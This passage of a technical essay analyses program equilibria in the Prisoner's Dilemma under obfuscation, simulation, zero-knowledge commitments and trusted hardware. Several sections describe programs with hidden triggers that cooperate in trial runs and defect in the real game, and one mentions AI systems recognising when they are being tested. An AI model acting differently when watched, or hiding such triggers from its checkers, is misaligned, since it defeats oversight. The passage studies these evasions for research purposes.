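This is less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating if ε is below 1/2. For ε = 0.1, it is 1.4.

With these payoffs, though, ε has to be smaller still, because an opponent can also randomise. Suppose ε = 0.4 and the opponent's program cooperates with probability 5/6. The grounded program then cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9. The opponent earns an average of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 when it cooperates and 5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 4.6 when it defects. Its overall average is about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating.

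If the opponent cooperates with probability q, its payoff keeps rising as q increases to 1 only if ε is at most 1/3. Two grounded programs therefore form an equilibrium in this game only up to that limit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3, but for a game in which a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. In that game, randomising gives the opponent no extra advantage.

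The grounded program uses the opponent's source code only to run it, so any obfuscator that preserves behaviour leaves the result unchanged. Both players can obfuscate their programs separately, and neither program needs to analyse the other's code. Black-box access to the opponent's program would be enough.

The obfuscated program must receive new random bits each time it runs. If it generated them from the two program texts instead, every copy in the chain would make the same choice, so they would either cooperate immediately or keep simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* treats the random numbers as an additional input. Treating them as input also suits iO, which is defined for programs that always give the same output for the same input.

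Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that simulates its opponent. CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, the grounded program will too. This follows from the definition of the grounded program, which either cooperates unconditionally or copies CIMCIC's action. The proof doesn't depend on CIMCIC's code, so CIMCIC's owner can obfuscate that code as long as the grounded program stays readable. If the grounded program's owner obfuscates that program instead, CIMCIC may be unable to find the proof.

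### More than two players

With three players, a grounded program might have to simulate both of its opponents. Each run would then start 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, or 1.8 for ε = 0.1. The average number of runs would grow at every level, and the probability that the process ends would be at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9 for the same ε.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Before running any simulations, their programs use the random numbers to set how many levels to run. They then give the simulated programs only the later part of the random sequence, so those programs set a smaller number of levels and the process is guaranteed to end.

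If all the programs receive the same random sequence, simulation can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold them to. Without shared randomness, it can't sustain some of these outcomes. The paper gives the example of three pirates who each get 10 gold pieces if they all cooperate. If the first pirate defects while the others cooperate, she gets 14 and they get nothing. The others can punish her only by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9.

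Without shared randomness, each pirate's program chooses its own number of levels, and the first pirate's program can defect only when its number is high. The other two programs may then fail to detect the defection at the same time. The first pirate gains 4 if she isn't punished and loses only 1 if she is. Cooper and his co-authors prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that use the others' code only by running it can't sustain full cooperation in this game. Text comparison can, so pirates who obfuscate their programs separately and have no shared randomness lose the full cooperation that readable code would have allowed.

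The version with shared randomness creates another problem for obfuscated programs. Each program also receives private random numbers, and the simulating program monitors the simulated program's memory to check whether it uses them. An obfuscated program may process all its inputs in scrambled form, including ones that don't affect its action. The simulating program would then wrongly flag the action as possibly dependent on the private numbers, and could punish the program. The owner can prevent this with a readable outer part that never passes the private numbers to the obfuscated code.

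### When nested simulations become too slow

An obfuscated grounded program has to run the opponent's program inside its own obfuscated computation. If the opponent's program is also obfuscated and simulates the first program, the slowdowns from obfuscation multiply.

Suppose the outermost run takes one second, apart from any simulations, and each additional level of nesting takes s times as long as the one before. The program reaches level j with probability (1 − ε)ʲ, and that level takes sʲ seconds. The expected total time is therefore

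> 1 + (1 − ε)s + (1 − ε)²s² + … = 1 / (1 − (1 − ε)s),

provided (1 − ε)s is less than 1. Otherwise, it is infinite. For ε = 0.1, the expected time is 10 seconds with no slowdown and 100 seconds when s = 1.1. It becomes infinite once s reaches 10/9, or about 1.11.

A larger ε shortens the chain, but in this game ε can't exceed 1/3 without making it profitable to defect some of the time. Even at that limit, the expected time is finite only if s is below 1.5, so an obfuscator that only doubled the running time at each level would make it infinite.

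The programs would still halt with probability 1, but if s = 1,000, the second nested level would take about 12 days and the third about 32 years. For ε = 0.1, 73% of games reach the third level. If the shared computer treats a timeout as defection, most of these games will end in mutual defection.

The players can keep the slowdown from multiplying by having the shared computer run each simulation separately and return only the resulting action. If each run takes one second, including the slowdown, the expected total for ε = 0.1 is 10 seconds, regardless of s. A readable outer part could decide whether to simulate, request the run and pass the result to the obfuscated code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obfuscated code would receive only "cooperate" or "defect", so a two-row table could replace it. Obfuscation could hide more in games with more actions.

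With several players, the shared computer should also store simulation results. Otherwise, Cooper and his co-authors' programs would repeat the same simulations many times, and their expected running time can be infinite even without obfuscation. Storing the results makes the expected running time finite and polynomial in 1/ε, as long as choosing an action from past results is fast.

In Filan's interview, Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise two grounded programs and work out, without running the whole chain, that they will cooperate. Obfuscation would prevent this, but the grounded program contains no secrets, so a player who uses it without private additions has no reason to obfuscate it.

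The table compares the three approaches when both players use the same one. The results for readable code come from the published papers, while the other two columns are deductions from the definitions.

| Approach | Readable code | Separately obfuscated with iO | Ideal black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (CliqueBot) | Cooperates if the texts are identical | Fails, unless both players submit the same obfuscated string | Fails, because there is no text to compare |
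| Proof search (FairBot, DupocBot) | Cooperates even if the texts differ, given a long enough search | Efficient search may fail even if there is a short proof; exhaustive search should work but takes exponential time | Has no code to reason about, so it can only use the results of completed runs |
| Simulation (Oesterheld's grounded program) | Cooperates, and is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3 with the payoffs used here | Cooperates, but needs separate runs to keep the slowdown from multiplying | Cooperates, if one black box can serve as the input to another |

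## When hidden code removes the gains from transparency

Programs that simulate each other can still cooperate after obfuscation, because each can run the other's code on the input that code will receive in the real game. If they can't do this, a player may be able to defect without the opponent's program detecting it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that letting programs observe each other achieves nothing when both players can always defect undetected.

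### Undetectable deviations

The model represents partial knowledge of an opponent's program with a transparency map, τ. In the original program game, player 2's program receives the text of player 1's program π. Here it receives τ₂(π), a probability distribution over the programs that player 1 might have submitted. The map reveals π completely if τ₂(π) puts all its probability on π, and reveals nothing if τ₂ gives the same distribution for every π. Between these extremes, τ₂(π) might cover every program that gives the same results as π in some set of tests.

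Player 1 has undetectable deviations if a suitable replacement program always exists. More exactly, take any program π that player 1 might submit, any observation μ that player 1's program might receive, and any action x. There must be a program ρ such that:

- player 2's program can't tell ρ from π, so τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π); and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. To see why, suppose π₁ and π₂ form a program equilibrium in which the players take actions a₁ and a₂, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂.

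1. Player 1's program receives some observation μ about π₂. By definition, there is a program ρ that looks the same as π₁ and plays x on μ.
2. Suppose player 1 submits ρ instead. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays a₂.
3. Player 2 has changed nothing, so ρ receives μ and plays x. The outcome is now x against a₂.
4. In an equilibrium this switch can't benefit player 1, so a₁ must already be as good a reply to a₂ as x is.

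The same argument applies to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium is still a program equilibrium, as it is when the programs are readable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection.

Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) had applied a similar idea to security patrols. An attacker watches a guard's routine before acting but can't tell some of the guard's actions apart, so the guard can build a reputation only for what the attacker sees. In one example with four actions, partial observation preserves part of the gain from being watched. The player being watched gets 2 if the observer sees nothing, 3.5 if the observer can tell only which of two pairs the action belongs to, and 6.5 if the observer sees everything.

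A result about pure equilibria may not hold when players can randomise. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) describes an example by Bagwell in which one player commits to a move and the other sees the wrong move 1% of the time. This noise removes the equilibrium that rewards commitment if the players can't randomise, but an equilibrium with similar payoffs remains if they can.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, randomising doesn't help if each player can find a look-alike of their own program that defects in every real game. The opponent acts the same against the look-alike as against the original, whatever mixture of programs the opponent uses. The look-alike therefore earns 2 more than the original whenever the original and the opponent's program would both have cooperated, and 1 more whenever only the original would have.

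### Four ways to observe a program

Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to full and zero transparency and briefly mention black-box testing. The comparison below is deduced from their theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| What the opponent's program can use | Can a player defect undetected? | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| The readable text | No | Yes |
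| Queries on any input, including its own program | No | Yes |
| Results on a fixed list of tests that omits the real input | Yes | No |
| Queries on any input, when the real run adds a token it lacks | Yes | No |

**Readable text.** Player 1 can't change anything without player 2's program receiving a different text. CliqueBot relies on this.

If player 1 obfuscates a program afresh, player 2's program receives unfamiliar text whether or not the program is honest, and it may be unable to distinguish an honest program from one with a hidden trigger for defecting. Suppose player 2's program would cooperate with the honest version, and swapping in the version with the trigger changes its action with probability at most ε. Player 1 earns 5 by defecting if player 2 cooperates and 1 if player 2 defects, so the swap earns player 1 at least 5(1 − ε) + ε = 5 − 4ε. This is more than the 3 from mutual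 cooperation whenever ε is below 1/2. But the swap works only if the trigger responds to the real game and not to any test that player 2's program can run first.

Suppose player 2's program can make unlimited queries to player 1's program, running it on any input, including the text of player 2's program. Player 1's program receives the same text in the real game, so a replacement that defects in the game also defects in the trial, even if it is obfuscated.

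Player 2's program needs only one query, as long as it chooses the right input. If player 1's program makes random choices, the query returns one sample of its behaviour, which is all Oesterheld's grounded program needs.

Suppose player 2's program receives only the actions player 1's program takes on a fixed list of ten agreed inputs, and the real input isn't on the list. Player 1 can then submit a program that cooperates on those ten inputs and defects on all others.

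Reciprocator has this weakness because it tests its opponent only against a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues' experiments include TitForTatBot, which uses the same rule, and OBot, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate even with a defector. OBot passes TitForTatBot's test because it cooperates with the program that always cooperates. It then defects against TitForTatBot, which would not cooperate with a defector.

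Choosing the tests at random helps if they are likely enough to include the real input. If they include it with probability p, a player who defects only on the real input earns 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p on average, which is less than 3 when p exceeds 1/2.

A better remedy is to make the tests look like the real game. Suppose every run includes a random serial number, and player 2's program tries player 1's program once with a different number, then copies the result. If player 1's program defects on a share q of the numbers, it passes the trial with probability 1 − q. On average, player 1 earns

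> (1 − q)(3 + 2q) + q² = 3 − q − q².

This is below 3 for every q above zero, so a single trial is enough to deter defection.

**A token that the opponent lacks.** Serial numbers are harmless because player 2's program can make up its own. Suppose instead that the shared computer picks a secret 128-bit string s and publishes t = G(s), where G is the generator from the earlier trigger examples. It gives s to player 1's program as a token, but only in the real run. Player 1 submits an obfuscated program that defects if G maps its token to t and cooperates otherwise.

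Player 2's program can run this code on its own text with any number of made-up tokens, but it can't guess s, so every trial run results in cooperation. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides the trigger in the code, as in the earlier examples, even though t is public. Player 1 earns 5 and player 2 earns 0. If both players can hide a trigger this way, cooperation based on trial runs is no longer an equilibrium, although two players who have agreed on one exact text can still cooperate by comparing texts.

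Player 2 could avoid the loss if the shared computer gave both programs the same token, because player 2's program could then include it in the trial. Player 2 could also avoid it if player 1's code were readable, because player 2's program could find the line that checks the token and refuse to cooperate.

Outside a game, the token could be a signed timestamp or a bank's confirmation that money has moved. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that cooperation through simulation depends on the simulated program being unable to tell whether it is being simulated. Duclaux and colleagues see the same problem with AI systems that can recognise when someone is testing them.

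Cooperation fails in the last two cases because the trials no longer show what the program will do in the real game. Obfuscation alone doesn't make the trials unreliable, but it does harm in the token case by hiding a check that a reader would otherwise have seen.

### Programs that run only once

Trial runs can expose the selling program's price or HandshakeBot's secrets, so owners may have good reasons to prevent them. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed programs that a user can run on only one input of their choice. The user learns nothing about the program except the output.

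Since users can copy software, Goldwasser and colleagues add simple memory devices. Each device holds two keys and releases only the first one the user asks for.

The program itself is a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit that the user needs one key per input bit to evaluate. Each input bit has its own device, which stores one key for 0 and another for 1. Once the user has chosen a key for every bit, they can evaluate the circuit only on that input. Apart from the devices, the construction needs only one-way functions. A program that reads an opponent's 1,000-byte text would need 8,000 devices, one for each bit.

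The 2022 blog post *One-Time Programs* explains that the hardware that one-time programs require didn't exist in practice. It describes later work of the same name that tried to use hardware already present in phones and cloud services. According to *Towards Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware*, even quantum information can't provide secure one-time memories without further assumptions, so the paper proposes combining it with reusable hardware tokens.

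In a program game, a one-time program, which can be run only once, protects its owner's secrets but also prevents the opponent from checking it. If player 2's program uses that run as a trial, player 1's program can't be run again in the real game. If it skips the trial, player 1 can defect undetected.

Two copies would be enough to restore cooperation with the payoffs used here. Suppose player 2's program picks one copy at random, runs it on its own text and copies the resulting action, while the shared computer uses the other copy for the real game. If player 1 makes one copy treacherous, there are two equally likely results:

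- The trial uses the honest copy. Player 2 cooperates, the treacherous copy defects, and player 1 earns 5.
- The trial uses the treacherous copy. Player 2 defects, the honest copy cooperates, and player 1 earns 0.

The average is 2.5, less than the 3 that player 1 would earn with two honest copies. With two treacherous copies, player 1 would earn only 1. The choice has to be random, because a player who knew which copy would face the trial could make only the other one treacherous. The owner still keeps most secrets. For example, a buyer who runs the selling program twice gets only two yes-or-no answers about the price.

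### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with eight programs. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator scored −1. One program always cooperates, one always defects, and four test their opponent by running it. The other two are DupocBot and CupodBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

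Each program received a probability distribution over the eight possible opponents. The distribution gave more probability to programs that resembled the real opponent, either in their actions or their source code. The program then computed which of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperated if their total probability was at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution.

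Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the distribution would remove. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The search for equilibria covered transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

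| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution based on actions | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Distribution based on source code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level. To see which equilibrium players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs became more common if they earned more than average. At and above the thresholds, every population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations never reached full cooperation and almost always ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges, they instead kept cycling, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

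The thresholds depend on how these eight programs use their information. At any transparency above zero, the distribution gives its highest probability to the program that the opponent submitted. Each program receives the whole distribution, so it could identify its opponent exactly and detect any deviation, even at a transparency of 0.01. A program that cooperated whenever the most likely opponent was an exact copy of itself could sustain cooperation at that level, but all eight programs use the α rule. The results would be more informative about scarce information if each program received only a single random draw.

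A small set of programs also makes equilibrium easier to reach, because a player can switch to only seven alternatives. Duclaux and colleagues tested larger sets at full transparency. When they added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named target, in one case DupocBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Players who can write any program could design many more such attacks.

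The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. The table assumes one answer. If the other is correct, cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but it can also appear at low levels and disappear before returning.

Obfuscation would affect the two kinds of distribution differently. Separately obfuscated programs have unrelated texts, so comparing their source code would reveal little about which programs are alike, while comparing their actions would work as before.

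### A single measure of similarity

A program may need very little information about its opponent to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are. Suppose each program cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold, and the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players set their thresholds at 1, both programs always cooperate.

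Suppose player 1 now lowers their threshold by a small amount x. The number both programs receive rises by x, so player 2's program defects with probability x. Player 1's program defects with probability 2x, because its threshold has also fallen. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. Player 1 therefore gains 2x on average from their own program's defections and loses 3x from player 2's, a net loss of x.

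With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same change would give player 1 an average of 3 + x − 2x², so a small reduction would benefit player 1. To prevent this, the number would have to rise faster as the thresholds move apart.

The paper proves that a carefully chosen score of just one bit can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit them to. The score is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and a score of 1 triggers punishment.

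Neural networks can learn this kind of cooperation after first being trained to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents. When pairs of these networks then adapted to each other, they settled on partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. Their average payoff was about −2.8, on a scale where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5. Without the initial training, networks generally ended up defecting.

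A trusted mediator could compute the similarity score from the original programs before their owners obfuscate them. If the mediator has only the obfuscated versions, it can compare their actions on sample inputs, which is roughly how the experiment measured similarity. But a program that behaved differently only in the real game would barely change the average over those inputs, so it could defect while still appearing similar.

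### When the option to simulate helps or hurts

Simulation can be useful even when only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 to invest, and a company called Bobble, whose AI assistant could manage it. If Bobble cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

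Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, Bobble, and learn what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes such improvements possible whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, except in some games with tied payoffs.

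Obfuscation could remove this gain by making simulation more expensive. In the example, if simulating costs c thousand dollars, Bobble defects c% of the time and Alice's average gain is (25 − 1.25c) thousand dollars. Her gain falls to zero when simulating costs $20,000. If it costs more than that, she walks away and Bobble loses its $25,000 too.

A trial may also reveal less if the program makes random choices that the simulator can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar investment in which Alice gains $20,000 if the other side cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. By simulating, she learns only how likely each action is. The other side can then submit a program that cooperates five times in six, so Alice gains nothing on average if she trusts it. Since she can't recover the cost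 of simulating, she doesn't simulate, and cooperation breaks down.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose a safer investment that gains $10,000 or loses $25,000. The program now has to cooperate at least 88% of the time for her to choose the larger investment. At that rate, she expects to gain about $5,900, enough to pay for a cheap simulation.

In games of pure conflict, a player never benefits from being simulated. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A program that always makes the same choice against a given opponent loses every time if that opponent can run it first. The program can avoid this by using fresh random bits, but not by obfuscating its code. In an equivalent example by Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, an opponent gains nothing from learning that a program plays rock, paper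 and scissors with equal probability, but wins every game if it can predict the program's next move.

Simulation can also harm both players. In another of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The first person then protects their share with a four-letter password. If the second person can simulate the first's choice of password, they will steal the money, so the first person refuses to start the business and neither earns the 100.

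Hiding the password would restore the gain here, and cryptographers know how to hide a password check. But anyone who held the obfuscated check could try all 456,976 four-letter passwords, so the owner would need a much longer one.

Gaining the ability to simulate the other player can leave a player worse off, even if simulation is free and voluntary. In one game, the simulator would get 2 and the other player 1 if neither could observe the other. Once the other player knows that the simulator may simulate them, they can commit to a different action, and the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.

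Threats make this problem worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. Suppose one player submits a program that runs the opponent's program and swerves if that program would go straight. The other player can test this program in advance, see that it gives way, and submit one that always goes straight.

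Obfuscation can't hide this willingness to give way, though preventing the opponent from running the program beforehand could. But a player whose program always goes straight wants the opponent to know it, so hiding the program's behaviour would remove that player's advantage. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a similar advantage for whoever commits first when commitments are irrevocable and can depend on other players' commitments. The first player can use a threat in one part of a game to extract concessions in another.

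## Proving a property of a program without showing it

Suppose a player's program ignores small threats but gives in to threats above some threshold. An opponent who knew the threshold would make a threat just above it. The player wants to keep the threshold secret, but may still need to convince the opponent that the program will honour a deal.

The owner has to keep the program and hand over something that nobody can run, because an opponent with an obfuscated copy could find the point with a few queries, just as a buyer finds the selling program's price. Cryptography offers two tools for this. A commitment fixes the program without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about the program is true without revealing anything else.

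### Committing to a secret

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It must be hiding, so that nobody can tell what is inside, and binding, so that the sender can't later open it to show something different.

In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) build commitments from remainders after division by a large prime q. Everyone knows q and two randomly chosen numbers, g and h. To commit to the bit 0, a seller picks a random exponent ρ and publishes the remainder of g^ρ. To commit to 1, the seller publishes the remainder of h^ρ instead. The seller opens the commitment by revealing ρ.

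Take q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. Modulo 23, 9 equals both 2⁵ (32 − 23 = 9) and 3², so a buyer who sees 9 can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. A seller who knew both exponents could open it either way, but could then also work out which power of g equals h (here 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3). Finding that power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and cryptographers believe it is infeasible for large primes.

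A seller with a large quantum computer could solve it and cheat. But a buyer couldn't use one to open an old commitment, since every possible commitment can stand for either bit. Obfuscated programs that rely on bilinear maps lack this protection.

### Proving something about the secret

A proof system must let honest provers convince the checker and prevent dishonest ones from doing so, except with negligible probability. To show that the checker learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, cryptographers use a simulator, as in the definition of virtual black-box obfuscation. *zk-Agreements* (2025) gives the usual requirement that the simulator, without knowing the secret, must produce proofs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from real ones.

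To prove that a commitment C contains a 1, the seller must show that they know an exponent ρ with C = h^ρ.

1. The seller picks a random number k and sends T = h^k.
2. The buyer replies with a random number e.
3. The seller sends z = k + eρ.
4. The buyer checks that h^z equals T × C^e.

A seller who could answer two different values of e for the same T could subtract one answer from the other and work out ρ. Someone who doesn't know ρ can therefore answer at most one value of e, and the buyer will almost certainly pick another. The buyer learns nothing about ρ, because they could have written such a conversation alone by choosing z and e first and calculating the T that fits.

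The same trick lets the seller prove that at least one of two commitments contains a 1 without revealing which. The seller makes up a conversation for one commitment and conducts the other honestly. The two values of e must add up to the number the buyer sent, so the seller can choose only one of them in advance.

### A price that stays hidden

Canetti and his co-authors use these proofs to sell an item at a secret price. Suppose the price is 700, which is 1010111100 in binary. The seller sends the buyer ten commitments, one for each bit, and the buyer then states the most they would pay. If that amount is 700 or more, the seller opens the commitments and the buyer pays 700.

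If the buyer says 639, the seller has to prove that the price is at least 640. A ten-bit number is at least 640 exactly when it has a 1 in the 512 place and another in the 256 or the 128 place. The seller therefore proves that the first commitment contains a 1, and that at least one of the next two does. The buyer learns only that the price is above 639. Unlike queries to an obfuscated program, every comparison needs the seller's help, so the seller can stop after one.

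Without a way to prove a property of a program while keeping the program secret, the seller would need a trusted go-between, who could leak the secret. Goethe once left his secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who told the publisher, and the publisher could then bid exactly that.

The seller can also prove facts about hidden prices before the buyer says anything. Suppose the seller charges s₁ for a half chance of getting the item and a further s₂ to raise that chance to certainty. The buyer reports a value and gets each half chance whose price is at most half that value, but gets nothing if s₁ is above that limit. With s₁ = 300 and s₂ = 200, a buyer who values the item at 550 gets nothing by telling the truth, because 275 is less than 300. They could gain 50 by claiming 600 and getting the item for 500. Telling the truth is always best if and only if s₁ is no higher than s₂. When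 this holds, the seller can prove it from the commitments without revealing either price.

### Committing to a whole program

The general result in Canetti and colleagues covers any mechanism, meaning a program that takes the players' reports and produces an outcome.

1. The designer publishes a commitment to the program, with a zero-knowledge proof that it has some stated property. Both use public random bits that nobody controls.
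2. The players check the proof and report their private information.
3. The designer announces the outcome, with a second proof that the committed program produces it from those reports.

The theorem gives two guarantees against anyone with limited computing power, except with a small probability ε. If both proofs pass, the outcome comes from a program that had the stated property and that the designer fixed before seeing any reports. If two programs with the property would give the same outcome, the players can't tell which one the designer used. Any one of four standard assumptions, including learning with errors (LWE), is enough for the theorem, whereas Jain, Lin and Sahai's 2020 construction of iO needs four assumptions together.

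The designer must already have an ordinary mathematical proof of the property. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes this logical proof from the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the logical proof exists. Obfuscated DupocBots would need zero-knowledge proofs of this kind to cooperate without revealing their original code. An honest owner could also prove that a program contains no hidden trigger, which a reader may be unable to confirm alone. For a program with inputs of fixed length, this means proving that a certain logical formula has no solution. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) deals with statements of this kind.

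### When each property depends on the other program

A seller can prove that an auction program is fair without mentioning any other program, but in a program game the useful properties concern the opponent. A player can easily prove that its program always cooperates, but that gives the opponent a reason to defect. The player would rather prove that its program cooperates with any program that has been proved to have this same property, and the definition of that property refers to itself.

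The players can avoid this problem by agreeing on a public checking program, K. It accepts a commitment and a proof if the proof shows that the committed program cooperates with every opponent K accepts. K has to refer to its own text, but programs can do that, as Howard's does. Each player proves this property of their own program without seeing the other's. If K accepts both, the programs cooperate with each other. A player whose program would defect against an accepted opponent can't produce a valid proof, and if the other program defects against anyone K rejects, that player earns at most 1 instead of 3.

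This construction is a deduction from the definitions, not a published theorem. It lets players make cooperation depend on verifiable properties of the opponent's program, which Duclaux and colleagues call the promise of program games, without anyone reading the program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves little to hide beyond the owner's reasons. In larger games, players could also hide how their programs respond to offers that the agreed property doesn't cover.

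A commitment also can't be run, so Oesterheld's grounded program would have nothing to simulate. The second proof in Canetti and colleagues' protocol only exposes cheating, so someone else has to punish it. A player who breaks a commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma will already have earned 5 when the cheating is exposed. A deposit worth more than 2 would cancel the gain. Alternatively, the shared computer could wait to carry out either action until both come with valid proofs, which would also stop a player from copying the opponent's commitment.

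### Letting the opponent run the test

Another proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption to let the opponent test the program without decrypting it.

1. Player 1 encrypts their program's source code and sends it to player 2.
2. Player 2 runs a test, the validator, on the encrypted code. It outputs 1 if the program looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't, and signs the answer with player 2's signing key. The signed answer is still encrypted.
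3. Player 1 decrypts it, checks that it is only a signed 0 or 1, and sends it back.
4. Player 2 checks the signature. Player 1 couldn't have forged it, so the answer must have come from the validator.

The flaw is that player 1 never sees what the validator tests. Player 2 could have it test whether the program would give in to a threat of $10,000, and the reply would look the same. Each run can reveal any one bit player 2 chooses, so ten runs could find a threshold among 1,024 possibilities. The signature may leak more, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message, and the validator could choose among them to encode parts of the source code.

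If the players agree on the test, player 1 can run it and prove the result in zero knowledge. The encrypted validator is therefore useful mainly when player 2 wants to keep the test private, but then player 1 can't know what information they are revealing.

### Trusted hardware and sealed arenas

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem inventors face when selling an idea. A buyer won't pay for the idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it they can use it without paying. In the proposed solution, both sides send AI agents to bargain inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that outsiders can't inspect. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor, and if they don't, it deletes everything.

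Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment and $400,000 without it. The agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the buyer pays $700,000 and keeps $300,000 of value. Stephenson and his co-authors prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the secret isn't valuable enough to make breaking the hardware worthwhile. Capping the buyer's budget makes the arrangement more tolerant of mistakes. In one example, where the most valuable invention is worth 1, the buyer still gains on average with payment errors of up to 0.6 with the cap and 0.4 without it.

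To protect more valuable secrets, the players can divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and the penalty is C, the secret is safe up to a value of

> kC(1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With three colluders, an even chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is $21 million. (An earlier line of the paper's derivation uses a different detection probability, but this is its final formula.)

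*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the same idea to program games. It suggests a secure box in which copies of the players' programs read each other's full code and report only their decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything that another player's program refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The players don't need a mediator to decide anything, but they must trust whoever built the box. They can limit the risk by sending a simple negotiating program that contains only what the deal requires.

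| Method | What the opponent learns | What the players have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated property and the action | A hardness assumption and the public checking program |
| Encrypted validator | One bit per run, of the opponent's choice, and possibly more through the signature | The encryption, and the opponent's choice of test |
| Trusted hardware | The agreed output | The processor's maker or, with several providers, that fewer than k collude |
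| Sealed arena | The verdict | Whoever builds and runs the arena, who might copy both programs |

### Disclosure that depends on the other program

Sometimes a deal is impossible unless a player reveals a secret, and revealing it to the wrong opponent would be dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing how strong country 2's army is. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little for a strong country 2 to accept, and a strong country 2 fights.

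Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 2 by attacking the right place and loses 3 by attacking the wrong one. It would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know the right place and gain 2 by attacking. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection and go to war.

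DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player's program choose what to disclose, as well as how to act, based on the other programs. The agreed program discloses its owner's information to anyone who also submitted it. It plays its part in the deal if everyone submitted it, and otherwise punishes those who didn't and discloses nothing to them. Country 2 would reveal its strength and its weak point only if country 1's program was bound not to attack.

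Their main theorem says that this can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player, whatever their private information, at least as much as the others could hold them to without revealing their own secrets to that player. It has some demanding conditions:

- Disclosure is verifiable, so players can withhold information but can't lie about it.
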